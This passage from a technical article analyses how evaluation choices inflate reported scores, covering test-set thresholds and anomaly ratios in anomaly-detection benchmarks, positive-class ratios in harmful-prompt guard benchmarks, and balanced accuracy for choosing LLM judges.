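3. Train on the normal items that remain.
4. Set the threshold on the test data, so that the number of flagged items equals the number of anomalies there.
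5. Calculate F1 on the same test data.

With a threshold set this way, precision, recall and F1 are always equal. If the test data contain 50 anomalies and the detector flags 50 items, there are as many false positives as missed anomalies. If 40 of those flags are correct, there are 10 of each, and all three scores are 0.80. Fourure and colleagues point out that if a paper reports three identical values, its threshold probably came from the true share of anomalies.

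Recycling also raises the share of anomalies in the test data, because it puts all the anomalies there but only some of the normal items. If a share c of the dataset is anomalous and a fraction β of the normal items goes into the test data, then the share of anomalies in the test data is m = c / (c + β·(1 − c)). A smaller test split therefore has a higher share of anomalies.

| Dataset | Items | Anomalies in the full data | Recycled, 20% split | Recycled, 5% split |
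| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhythmia | 452 | 14.6% | 46% | 77% |
| KDD Cup | 494,020 | 19.7% | 55% | 83% |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 2.5% | 11% | 34% |

Arrhythmia and Thyroid are medical datasets. KDD Cup consists of network connections, most of them attacks, so researchers by convention treat the ordinary connections as the anomalies.

### From 0.102 to 0.971

The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. Fourure and colleagues ran it 100 times under each protocol with default settings. The table gives the average scores, with the F1 of the always-positive baseline in brackets. The last column uses the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the test data.

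| | Textbook, 20% split | Recycled, 20% split | Recycled, 5% split | Recycled, 5% split, best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1, Arrhythmia | 0.451 (0.25) | 0.715 (0.63) | 0.867 (0.87) | 0.888 (0.87) |
| F1, KDD Cup | 0.102 (0.33) | 0.762 (0.71) | 0.940 (0.91) | 0.971 (0.91) |
| F1, Thyroid | 0.446 (0.05) | 0.647 (0.20) | 0.781 (0.50) | 0.803 (0.50) |
| Area under the ROC curve, Arrhythmia | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
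| Area under the ROC curve, KDD Cup | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Area under the ROC curve, Thyroid | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.929 |

F1 rises at every step on all three datasets, while the area under the ROC curve hardly changes because it depends only on how the detector ranks the items.

Some of the high scores mean little, because a rule that labels everything anomalous scores about as well. On the 5% split, this rule has an F1 of 0.87 on Arrhythmia, the same as the detector, and 0.91 on KDD Cup, where the detector scores 0.940. The detector keeps a large lead only on Thyroid, where two thirds of the test items are still normal.

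The first KDD Cup score is low for a different reason. Flagging a random 19.7% of the connections would give an F1 of 0.197, so at that threshold the detector did worse than chance.

The choice of procedure also changes which datasets look hardest by F1. Under the textbook procedure, KDD Cup looks by far the hardest, while Arrhythmia and Thyroid are about level. With recycling and a 20% split, KDD Cup looks the easiest and Thyroid the hardest. This order follows the share of anomalies in the test data (55% for KDD Cup, 46% for Arrhythmia and 11% for Thyroid) and is the reverse of the order by area under the ROC curve. Fourure and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, where anomalies lay on a circle around a cloud of normal points. By changing the share of anomalies, they got a higher F1 with a smaller circle, even though its anomalies were harder to separate from the normal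 points.

### How much comes from the ratio and how much from the threshold

Recycling changes both the ratio and the threshold. To separate their effects, one can calculate the detector's true and false positive rates from the published F1 scores. When precision, recall and F1 are equal, the true positive rate is F1 and the false positive rate is (1 − F1)·m/(1 − m), where m is the share of anomalies in the test set. These values are approximate for the textbook procedure, because the number of flagged items matches the number of anomalies only on the training data. The table gives the rates for KDD Cup and applies each pair to all three ratios. Bold scores correspond to the published results.

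| Threshold from | TPR | FPR | F1 at 19.7% anomalies | F1 at 55% | F1 at 83% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook procedure | 0.10 | 0.22 | **0.10** | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Recycled, 20% split | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.52 | **0.76** | 0.84 |
| Recycled, 5% split | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.86 | **0.94** |
| Best for the 5% split | about 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.89 | **0.97** |

Changing only the ratio (along the top row) raises F1 from 0.10 to 0.18. Changing only the threshold (down the 19.7% column) raises it from 0.10 to 0.63. Neither change alone brings F1 near 0.97.

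The threshold matters so much on KDD Cup because about a fifth of the normal items score higher than almost all the anomalies, and most of the anomalies score just below them. Lowering the threshold slightly, so that it flags 29% of the normal items instead of 22%, therefore raises recall from 0.10 to at least 0.76. On the other two datasets, the ratio accounts for more of the increase in F1. With the textbook threshold, going from the original ratio to that of the 5% split would raise F1 from 0.45 to about 0.61 on both, and the moving threshold accounts for the rest.

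Fourure and colleagues show why F1 is even more sensitive to the share of anomalies when the threshold depends on the test data. Suppose the test set gains an anomaly that scores just below the threshold. A fixed threshold misses it, so recall falls. But if the threshold is set to flag as many items as there are anomalies, the detector flags one more item, and recall rises when that item is an anomaly.

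They also write that leaving almost no normal items in the test data gives a near-perfect F1 on any dataset. This is true only if the threshold changes. With a fixed threshold, F1 cannot exceed 2·TPR/(1 + TPR), which is 0.19 for the textbook threshold on KDD Cup.

### The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, or average precision) cover all thresholds, so neither requires choosing one. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest and both rates rise from 0 to 1. AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item. AUPRC is the average of the precision measured at each anomaly when items are ranked from highest score to lowest.

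Suppose a detector ranks six items in this order: anomaly, normal, anomaly, normal, normal, normal. Of the eight pairs of an anomaly and a normal item, seven are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.875. Precision is 1 at the first anomaly and 2/3 at the second, so AUPRC is 0.83. If ten normal items with about the same score replace each normal item, AUROC is still 0.875, but precision at the second anomaly drops to 2/12 and AUPRC drops to 0.58.

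Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC of about m. In the experiment above, AUPRC on KDD Cup rose from 0.299 with 20% anomalies to 0.653 with 55% and 0.872 with 83%. The last figure is only about 0.04 higher than random scores would give.

Fourure and colleagues therefore recommend recycling the anomalies but reporting only AUROC. The extra anomalies make the AUROC estimate steadier. On Arrhythmia with a 20% split, recycling cut the standard deviation of AUROC from 0.065 to 0.020. With a 5% split, the deviation rose to 0.042 because only about 19 normal items were left.

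### Can a high AUROC hide mostly false alarms?

Many researchers distrust AUROC when anomalies are rare. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects it because even a small false positive rate can produce many false positives when negatives far outnumber positives.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 11 teams' software looked for early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with early cancer or its precursors. The winning system had an AUROC of 0.920. At the threshold where it found 90% of the positives, its precision was 0.320, which implies a false positive rate of about 27%. The organisers also resampled the positives to one per 100 normal images, the ratio they expect in routine check-ups. Precision then fell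 to 0.035, or about 28 false alarms for each correct one.

The objection is right about what AUROC leaves out, but AUPRC doesn't fix this. The same system had an AUPRC of 0.822 on the full test set, and a doctor couldn't have learned from that figure either that 96% of the alarms would be false in routine use. Precision at a stated recall, calculated for the ratio expected in practice, does show this.

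McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, challenge the common belief that AUPRC is the better score for comparing models when positives are rare. They write the two areas in a form that makes the difference visible:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − m) · average of FPR(t)/q(t)

Both averages are taken over the scores t of the positive items. FPR(t) is the share of negatives that score above t, and q(t) is the share of all items that score above t. Few items score above a high threshold, so q(t) is small there. As a result, a false positive near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC much more than one further down, whereas AUROC counts them equally.

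Suppose a detector ranks six items, from most to least anomalous, as normal, anomaly, normal, normal, normal, anomaly. Swapping the first two items or the last two corrects one misordered pair and raises AUROC by 0.125. But swapping the first two raises AUPRC from 0.42 to 0.67, while swapping the last two raises it only to 0.45.

The choice between AUPRC and AUROC therefore depends on which mistakes matter, not just on how rare positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when only the top of the ranking will be used and false positives are expensive, as in picking a few molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when missed positives are the main worry, as in cancer screening, or when nobody knows yet how the model will be used. They also prove that, under certain conditions, AUPRC favours improvements for groups in which positives are more common, which can be unfair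 to other groups.

They respond to the complaint that AUROC is misleadingly high by arguing that how high a metric is doesn't matter when choosing between models, as long as it rewards the right improvements. That addresses the concern of a researcher comparing detectors, but not that of a hospital deciding whether to use one. Even in comparisons, AUROC can hide poor performance at some thresholds because it averages over all of them. The KDD Cup detector has an AUROC of 0.74, yet the fifth of the data it scores highest contains fewer anomalies than a random fifth would.

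The belief spread partly through careless citation. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) still makes the claim, citing McDermott and colleagues when introducing the two areas and then describing AUPRC as "more informative in imbalanced settings".

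### What benchmarks do in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers partly follow the advice of Fourure and colleagues. Several now report AUROC first, and some explain why AUPRC is hard to compare across datasets. In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) tested detectors on 47 datasets from ADBench, the most widely used benchmark for anomalies in tabular data. Their main setting keeps the original share of anomalies in both training and test data. They report AUROC first, and for AUPRC they prefer each method's average rank, because the score depends strongly on the share of anomalies.

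Their second setting still moves every anomaly into the test data. On SpamBase, where 39.9% of the items are anomalies, the test set then has four normal items and about 1,680 anomalies, so labelling everything anomalous would give an F1 of 0.999. AUROC does not have this bias, but with only four normal items it is very noisy. Random scores would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for a single split.

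*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) documents image benchmarks whose test sets are also mostly anomalies. In MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products, 73% of the test images show defects. In the one-class version of CIFAR-10, one of the ten classes counts as normal and the other nine as anomalies, so 90% of the test images are anomalies. The always-positive baseline has an F1 of 0.84 on MVTec AD and 0.95 on one-class CIFAR-10.

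A more thorough change is to have the benchmark set the split instead of individual researchers. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,446 datasets with fixed training and test data. For 200 of them, the test labels are private and submissions are scored on an online leaderboard. None of the six earlier benchmarks the paper lists, including ADBench, had standard splits.

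F1 has not disappeared, and papers still set its threshold in different ways:

| Paper | Threshold for F1 |
| --- | --- |
| *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) | chosen on separate validation data, then applied unchanged to the test data |
| *ContraLog* (2026) | the 95th percentile of scores on the training data |
| *VAE-Inf* (2026) | flags the known share of positives, for example the top 0.17% for credit card fraud |
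| *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) | the one that gives the highest F1 |

The first two thresholds could be used on new data without test labels. The last gives an upper limit on F1, and the maritime paper describes it as one, but a reader who compares that limit with an F1 from a fixed threshold will overrate the detector.

Datasets with the same name can also differ in their share of anomalies. *LLM as Detector* (2026) lists 71 anomalies among 130 items for a dataset called Wine, while Bershtman and Cohen's version has 129 items, 7.8% of them anomalies. Labeling every item in the full dataset as an anomaly gives an F1 of 0.71 for the first version and 0.14 for the second.

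Switching to AUROC removes the effect of the ratio but not other faults in a protocol. Bershtman and Cohen found that ADBench's official code enlarges its twelve smallest datasets by copying items before splitting them into training and test data. On average, 88.5% of the test items in those datasets then had an identical copy in the training data, which makes normal items look more normal than they should. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, studied detectors that look for unusual graphs, such as graphs of molecules. One benchmark's code saved the version of each detector that scored best on the test labels during training. This raised the average AUROC of its 12 detectors by 5.12 points out of 100 compared with using the final version of each.

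## Harmful-prompt classifiers averaged over benchmarks that are 13% to 100% harmful

Chatbot services often run a classifier called a guard model alongside the main language model. It reads each prompt before the chatbot answers and labels it safe or harmful. The service can then block the prompt, log it or send it for review. Many guards can also check the chatbot's answers.

Developers compare harmful-prompt classifiers by F1 on a shared set of public benchmarks, with "harmful" as the positive class, and usually rank them by average F1. The share of harmful prompts in these benchmarks ranges from 13% to 100%. Two of the most common benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flags every prompt gets a perfect F1 on them.

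### The benchmarks and their class counts

The counts in the table below come from *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The last two columns show the F1 of a hypothetical guard that flags 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of safe ones, and the F1 of flagging every prompt.

| Benchmark | Safe | Harmful | Positive ratio | F1 of the example guard | F1 of flagging everything |
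| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 2,491 | 362 | 12.7% | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,158 | 522 | 31.1% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| WildGuardTest | 971 | 754 | 43.7% | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | 44.4% | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Aegis | 126 | 233 | 64.9% | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| HarmBench prompts | 0 | 239 | 100% | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The example guard has the same error rates on every benchmark, but its F1 ranges from 0.80 to 0.95.

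Published counts of the prompts in WildGuardTest differ. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced the test set in *WildGuard*, which lists 946 safe and 810 harmful prompts in one table, while another table adds up to 945 and 754. They started with 1,725 prompts and dropped labels on which no two annotators agreed. The table above has 971 safe prompts, 26 more than 945, probably because it counts 26 prompts without an agreed label as safe.

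Recent papers also use Aegis 2.0, the successor to Aegis, whose class counts would have to come from the dataset itself.

### Benchmarks without safe prompts

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain no safe prompts, so a guard cannot raise a false alarm on them. Precision is 1 for any guard that flags at least one prompt, and F1 becomes 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. This is higher than recall unless recall is 0 or 1. For example, Google's ShieldGemma finds 96 of the 239 harmful prompts in HarmBench, which is a recall of 40%, but its F1 is 0.573.

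Including such benchmarks in an average F1 favors classifiers that flag more prompts. Rao and colleagues average F1 over ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. A classifier that flagged every prompt would average 0.70 on these five, compared with 0.744 for the original Llama Guard and 0.418 for OpenAI's Moderation API.

The average can also influence how developers build a guard. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) describe a small guard that predicts whether a prompt is safe and which kinds of harm it involves. They compared using the safety prediction alone with a rule that also flags a prompt if the guard predicts any kind of harm, which can add flags but not remove them.

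| Benchmark | Safety prediction only | Either prediction | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.730 | 0.690 | −0.040 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.857 | 0.852 | −0.005 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.874 | 0.875 | +0.001 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.934 | 0.977 | +0.043 |
| HarmBench | 0.958 | 0.990 | +0.032 |
| Average of five | 0.870 | 0.877 | +0.007 |

Zaratiana and colleagues chose the second rule because its average is higher. All of the gain comes from the two benchmarks where extra flags can't lower the score. On the other three, the average F1 falls from 0.820 to 0.806. The second rule might still be the right choice for a service where missed harm matters more than false alarms, but the higher overall average doesn't establish that.

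### What "macro-averaged F1" means in these papers

Zaratiana and colleagues call their scores macro-averaged F1 and say they follow the protocol of Rao and colleagues, who call theirs just F1. Macro-averaging usually means calculating F1 once with "harmful" as the positive class and once with "safe", then taking the mean. For the example guard on ToxicChat, this would give 0.88 instead of 0.80.

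On the all-harmful benchmarks, a guard that wrongly passes even one prompt has an F1 of zero for the safe class, so the mean of its F1 scores for the two classes cannot exceed 0.50. The scores of 0.977 and 0.990 on these benchmarks must therefore be for the harmful class alone.

A single run on the 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests can have an F1 of 0.974 (95 found) or 0.980 (96 found), but not 0.977. Zaratiana and colleagues tested four rules on this benchmark, and a single run could not have produced any of the four F1 scores they reported. Perhaps they averaged several runs or used a different version of the benchmark.

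*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on two guards by the company Astroware AI, gives "macro-F1" yet another meaning, the unweighted average of the harmful-class F1 over seven benchmarks. ToxicChat, with 2,853 prompts, therefore counts as much as SimpleSafetyTests, with 100.

### Scores from 2026

HaloGuard's developers compare its 0.8-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions with eight other guards. The table shows four of the ten, followed by the mean of all ten. The last column is the F1 of a hypothetical guard with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 on every benchmark.

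| Benchmark | Positive ratio | LlamaGuard4 | NemoGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | HaloGuard 4B | Mean of ten | Fixed rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 12.7% | 0.513 | 0.756 | 0.689 | 0.845 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31.1% | 0.735 | 0.810 | 0.688 | 0.874 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| WildGuardTest | 43.7% | 0.730 | 0.816 | 0.889 | 0.962 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Aegis | 64.9% | 0.678 | 0.814 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
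| Aegis 2.0 | not given | 0.706 | 0.868 | 0.861 | 0.892 | 0.83 | |
| HarmBench | 100% | 0.972 | 0.752 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Average of seven | | 0.759 | 0.829 | 0.862 | 0.921 | 0.84 | |
| Average without the last two benchmarks | | 0.672 | 0.813 | 0.808 | 0.891 | 0.80 | |

The smaller HaloGuard averages 0.909. Both versions lead the other guards with or without the all-harmful benchmarks, and their lead is larger without them. NemoGuard's average ranks eighth of ten over all seven benchmarks, but fourth over the five that include safe prompts. The drop to eighth reflects a real weakness, since NemoGuard finds only 144 of the 239 HarmBench prompts, but the average doesn't show that the weakness is in recall.

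Averages from different papers are not comparable, even for the same guard. The WildGuard model averages 0.861 in the paper by Rao and colleagues, 0.880 in Zaratiana and colleagues, 0.858 in the HaloGuard report, and 0.842 in *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). These averages differ because the papers use different sets of benchmarks. WildGuard's scores on each benchmark are nearly identical in all four. For LlamaGuard4, leaving out ToxicChat and the original Aegis raises the average from 0.759 to 0.825.

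Flagging every prompt would also be a useful comparison on mixed benchmarks. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts. 57% of them were harmful because the sample combined 1% of a collection of unsafe prompts with 1% of the safe prompts in a collection of real conversations. PolyGuard 8B has the highest F1, 0.912. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.73, and six of the 18 guards score lower.

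### How much of the difficulty comes from the ratio

The mean F1 of the ten guards rises with the share of harmful prompts, from ToxicChat, which has the smallest share, through OpenAI Moderation, WildGuardTest and Aegis to the two all-harmful benchmarks. With the same error rates on both, the invented guard in the last column gets an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on Aegis, so the low mean on ToxicChat does not show that its prompts are the hardest.

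*Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it reports both F1 and the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the share of harmful prompts. It gives both scores for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 and for the paper's own guard, Breeze Guard, in the mode where Breeze Guard reasons before answering.

| | ToxicChat: area / F1 | Aegis: area / F1 |
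| --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Breeze Guard | 0.84 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.83 |

Both guards separate harmful from safe prompts better on ToxicChat than on Aegis, but their F1 is much lower on ToxicChat. Breeze Guard's F1 of 0.83 on Aegis is only 0.04 higher than the 0.79 from flagging every prompt. The share of harmful prompts may not explain the whole gap in F1 between the benchmarks, because the threshold may also suit one better than the other.

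The ratio does not fully explain the scores. The mean on OpenAI Moderation is 0.76, while fixed error rates that fit ToxicChat would give 0.85. This gap is probably due in part to how harm is defined. The labels in OpenAI Moderation cover eight categories, including hate, violence and self-harm, so a guard trained on a broader policy will flag some prompts that are labeled safe.

OpenAI's Moderation API has the reverse problem. Its F1 on the OpenAI Moderation benchmark is 0.790, which requires a recall of at least 0.65. On HarmBench it finds 12 of 239 prompts, a recall of 0.05, although HarmBench would be one of its best benchmarks if only the share of harmful prompts mattered. HarmBench includes requests about cybercrime, disinformation and copyright, which fall largely outside the API's categories.

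WildGuardTest allows a cleaner test of how content affects F1, because Rao and colleagues report separate scores for direct requests and for adversarial ones, which disguise their purpose, for instance as fiction. The share of harmful requests is nearly the same in both parts, at 46% for direct requests and 43% for adversarial ones. The original Llama Guard has an F1 of 0.705 on direct requests and 0.326 on adversarial ones. The WildGuard model, which was trained on both kinds, drops only from 0.917 to 0.855. Disguising the requests therefore changes Llama Guard's F1 more than going from 13% to 100% harmful changes the example guard's.

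Labelling choices can change both the share of positives and the error rates. Aegis has a "needs caution" label for borderline prompts, which Hsu and colleagues count as harmful. Counting them as safe would lower the share of positives and turn some correct flags into false alarms. Annotators also disagree about what is harmful, and in WildGuardTest the three annotators' agreement on prompts had a kappa of 0.55.

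### HaloGuard's review of 1,420 failures

HaloGuard's developers checked how many of its apparent errors were really mislabeled benchmark examples. They reviewed 1,420 failures against their constitution, the written policy from which they had generated the guard's training data. They judged 731 to be mislabeled, 648 to be genuine errors and 41 too ambiguous to decide.

Almost all the mislabels the developers found were harmless prompts labeled harmful. They attributed 77% of the missed prompts to wrong labels, but only 3% of the false alarms. These percentages imply about 930 misses and 490 false alarms. The benchmarks label prompts such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful. Correcting the mislabels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 0.095 to 0.031 and raised its F1 from 0.909 to 0.953.

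The examples are convincing, and they suggest that the benchmark understates recall for guards that ignore harmless jokes. The corrected scores are less convincing. The developers judged the guard by the policy they had trained it on, which a competitor's guard would not match as well. They also reviewed only failures, so if the guard flags a harmless joke that the benchmark labels harmful, it still counts as a success. Such corrections can only raise the score, so the developers are too generous in calling the new figures a "conservative lower bound".

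The reported fall in the false positive rate, from 0.043 to 0.032, is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. The developers attribute it to moving mislabelled prompts from the harmful group to the safe group. To explain the fall, the safe group would have to grow by about a third, but the change in the miss rate implies that only about 7% of the harmful prompts moved. That would be enough only if harmful prompts outnumbered safe ones by more than four to one. The original F1 and error rates fit a test set that is about one-third harmful, in which case the false positive rate would fall only to about 0.04.

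### Precision in live traffic

Precision in use depends on the share of harmful prompts among all requests to a service, which the benchmark tables do not provide. ToxicChat comes closest because it uses prompts from real users of an online demo of the chatbot Vicuna. But it is a sample made for a benchmark, and people trying out a research demo may behave differently from people using a bank's or a school's service. Without knowing that share, one can only calculate precision for assumed values.

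The table does this for the example guard and for the smaller HaloGuard, using the latter's reported average recall of 0.905 and average false positive rate of 0.043.

| Harmful share | Example guard: precision / F1 | HaloGuard 0.8B: precision / F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.7%, as in ToxicChat | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.18 / 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.04 |

If 0.1% of a million prompts are harmful, the example guard catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flags 49,950 safe ones. For half its flags to be right, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. The benchmarks have too few safe prompts to verify such a low rate. A guard with that rate would raise about one false alarm on WildGuardTest's 971 safe prompts, and a guard that raises none on Aegis's 126 could still have a true false positive rate of 2%.

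Small differences in the false positive rate matter much more when only 1% of prompts are harmful than on the benchmarks. The HaloGuard report gives two sets of averages for the 4B model: a recall of about 0.92 with a false positive rate of 0.047, and a recall of 0.904 with a rate of 0.035. The average F1 is 0.921 in both. With 1% of prompts harmful, precision would be 0.17 for the first set and 0.21 for the second.

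The contrast is larger in HaloGuard's multilingual test. The smaller model's F1 is 0.861, only about 0.05 below its English average, but its false positive rate is 0.239, compared with 0.043 in English. If 1% of prompts were harmful, its precision would be 0.04. For Indic languages, it flags 68.5% of safe prompts and still has an F1 of 0.662. The error rates imply that about 43% of the test prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.60.

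Most papers on guards give only F1 for each benchmark, which is not enough to calculate precision at a different share of harmful prompts. HaloGuard 4B's F1 of 0.845 on ToxicChat could mean that it finds every harmful prompt and flags 5.3% of the safe ones, or that it finds 73% of the harmful prompts and flags no safe ones. If 1% of prompts were harmful, its precision would be 0.16 in the first case and 1.00 in the second.

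These estimates may be too pessimistic, because many benchmarks deliberately include safe prompts that look dangerous. XSTest's safe prompts are worded like its harmful ones, and Hsu and colleagues built their benchmark of 200 harmful and 200 safe prompts the same way. A guard will probably flag a far smaller share of ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or help with spreadsheets. Measuring the false positive rate on a large random sample of ordinary requests, which are much easier to collect than harmful prompts, would show whether the estimates are too pessimistic.

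Low precision also matters less if a flag leads only to a second check. HaloGuard's developers suggest sending uncertain prompts from the small model to the large one. At 1% harmful, 15% of the prompts that the example guard flags are harmful, so a second guard checking only those prompts would see a much higher share of harmful ones. If the second guard had the same recall and false positive rate and made independent errors, 77% of the prompts flagged by both would be harmful, and the pair would catch 81% of all harmful prompts. In practice, precision would rise less, because the two guards would tend to make mistakes on the same prompts.

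### The benchmarks as tests of recall

The all-harmful benchmarks are useful as tests of recall. Harmful prompts are rare in real traffic, but their rarity does not affect recall.

SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 hand-written prompts about subjects such as suicide, child abuse and fraud. A guard that misses many of them is clearly faulty, but the benchmark hardly separates good guards, since nine of the ten in the HaloGuard comparison flag at least 96 prompts. Even a guard that flags all 100 could have a true recall of 0.96, according to the Wilson interval.

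Reporting "96 of 100 found" would be clearer than an F1 of 0.98, and a separate test on safe prompts could measure the false positive rate. Rao and colleagues do something similar in a simulated chat where guards check both prompts and answers. They use 2,000 harmful and 250 safe prompts, all adversarial, and report how often harmful requests succeed and how often the system refuses safe ones. F1 would be nearly useless on this mix, because flagging every prompt would score 0.94.

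| Guard added to the chatbot | Harmful requests that succeed | Safe requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

Here it is easy to tell missed attacks from refusals of safe requests. Llama Guard 2 misses most attacks, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive refuses 40 of the 250 safe requests and WildGuard refuses one.

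## Choosing an LLM judge: when the positive ratio reverses the ranking

An LLM judge is a language model that labels other models' responses, for example by whether they break a safety policy. Developers use judges mainly to measure how often a model misbehaves. They run several models on the same prompts, have the judge label every response, and compare the shares labeled as violations. A single judge error changes a share only slightly, whereas a guard model's error blocks someone's prompt. Developers use these shares to decide which model to release, so the judge needs to rank the models correctly.

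Developers choose an LLM judge by scoring the candidates on a golden set, a collection of responses with human labels. Collot and colleagues argue that the score should be balanced accuracy. In one of their examples, the F1 ranking of two judges reverses if violations make up 12% of the golden set instead of 8.3%.

### How a judge distorts a violation rate

Suppose a model breaks the policy in a share x of its responses. The judge flags a share TPR of those violations and a share FPR of the harmless responses, so the rate it measures is

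y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x)

The example from Collot and colleagues has a golden set of 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 of the 917 harmless responses (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.145). Judge B finds 47 and wrongly flags 69 (TPR 0.57, FPR 0.075). The equation gives the rates they would measure for models with different true rates:

| True violation rate | Measured by A | Measured by B |
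| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 15.7% | 8.5% |
| 8% | 19.4% | 11.5% |
| 12% | 21.9% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 32.1% |

Both judges overstate the violation rate when it is low, because false positives then outnumber missed violations, and understate it when it is high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel when the true rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 38% for A and 15% for B.

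A constant error would not matter for comparing models. If two models have true rates that differ by Δx, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

Δy = (TPR − FPR)·Δx

The judge therefore shrinks every true difference by the same factor, TPR − FPR. This factor is Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that labels at random or flags everything. A has a J of 0.61 and B has 0.49, so a true difference of 4 percentage points, from 8% to 12%, appears as 2.5 points with A and 2.0 with B.

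Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy because its scale from 0 to 1 is more familiar. Balanced accuracy also stays the same if "safe" becomes the positive class, and it doesn't depend on the positive ratio. This is useful because developers don't know which responses are violations until someone has labelled them, so the share of violations in a golden set is often arbitrary.

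### Where the ranking reverses

On the golden set, A has higher balanced accuracy, but B has higher F1, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) and accuracy. The table compares these scores with those the judges would get if violations made up 50% of the set and the judges' error rates stayed the same.

| Score | A / B at 8.3% violations | A / B at 50% | A is ahead when violations exceed |
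| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0% |
| F1 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 11.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.74 | 15.5% |
| Accuracy | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 27% |

The crossover for F1 follows from the formula in the first section. With r negatives for each positive, F1 is 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + r·FPR). Setting the two judges' scores equal and solving for r gives

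r = (TPR_A − TPR_B) / (TPR_B·FPR_A − TPR_A·FPR_B) = 0.193 / 0.025 = 7.7

The positive ratio is then 1/(1 + 7.7), or 11.5%, and both judges have an F1 of 0.53. Above 11.5%, the extra violations that A finds raise its F1 by more than its extra false positives lower it. The ranking reverses only because B has the higher ratio of TPR to FPR (7.5, compared with 5.2 for A). If A had the higher TPR-to-FPR ratio as well as the higher TPR, it would have the higher F1 at every positive ratio.

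The golden set has 11 harmless responses for each violation. If the developers randomly removed 280 of the 917 harmless responses, A would have the higher F1, and they would pick a different judge despite learning nothing new about either one.

### How certain the two rankings are

The F1 scores of A and B differ by 0.02, while the standard-error formula for F1 gives an uncertainty of about 0.04 for each. The F1 scores on this golden set therefore give little evidence about which judge is better.

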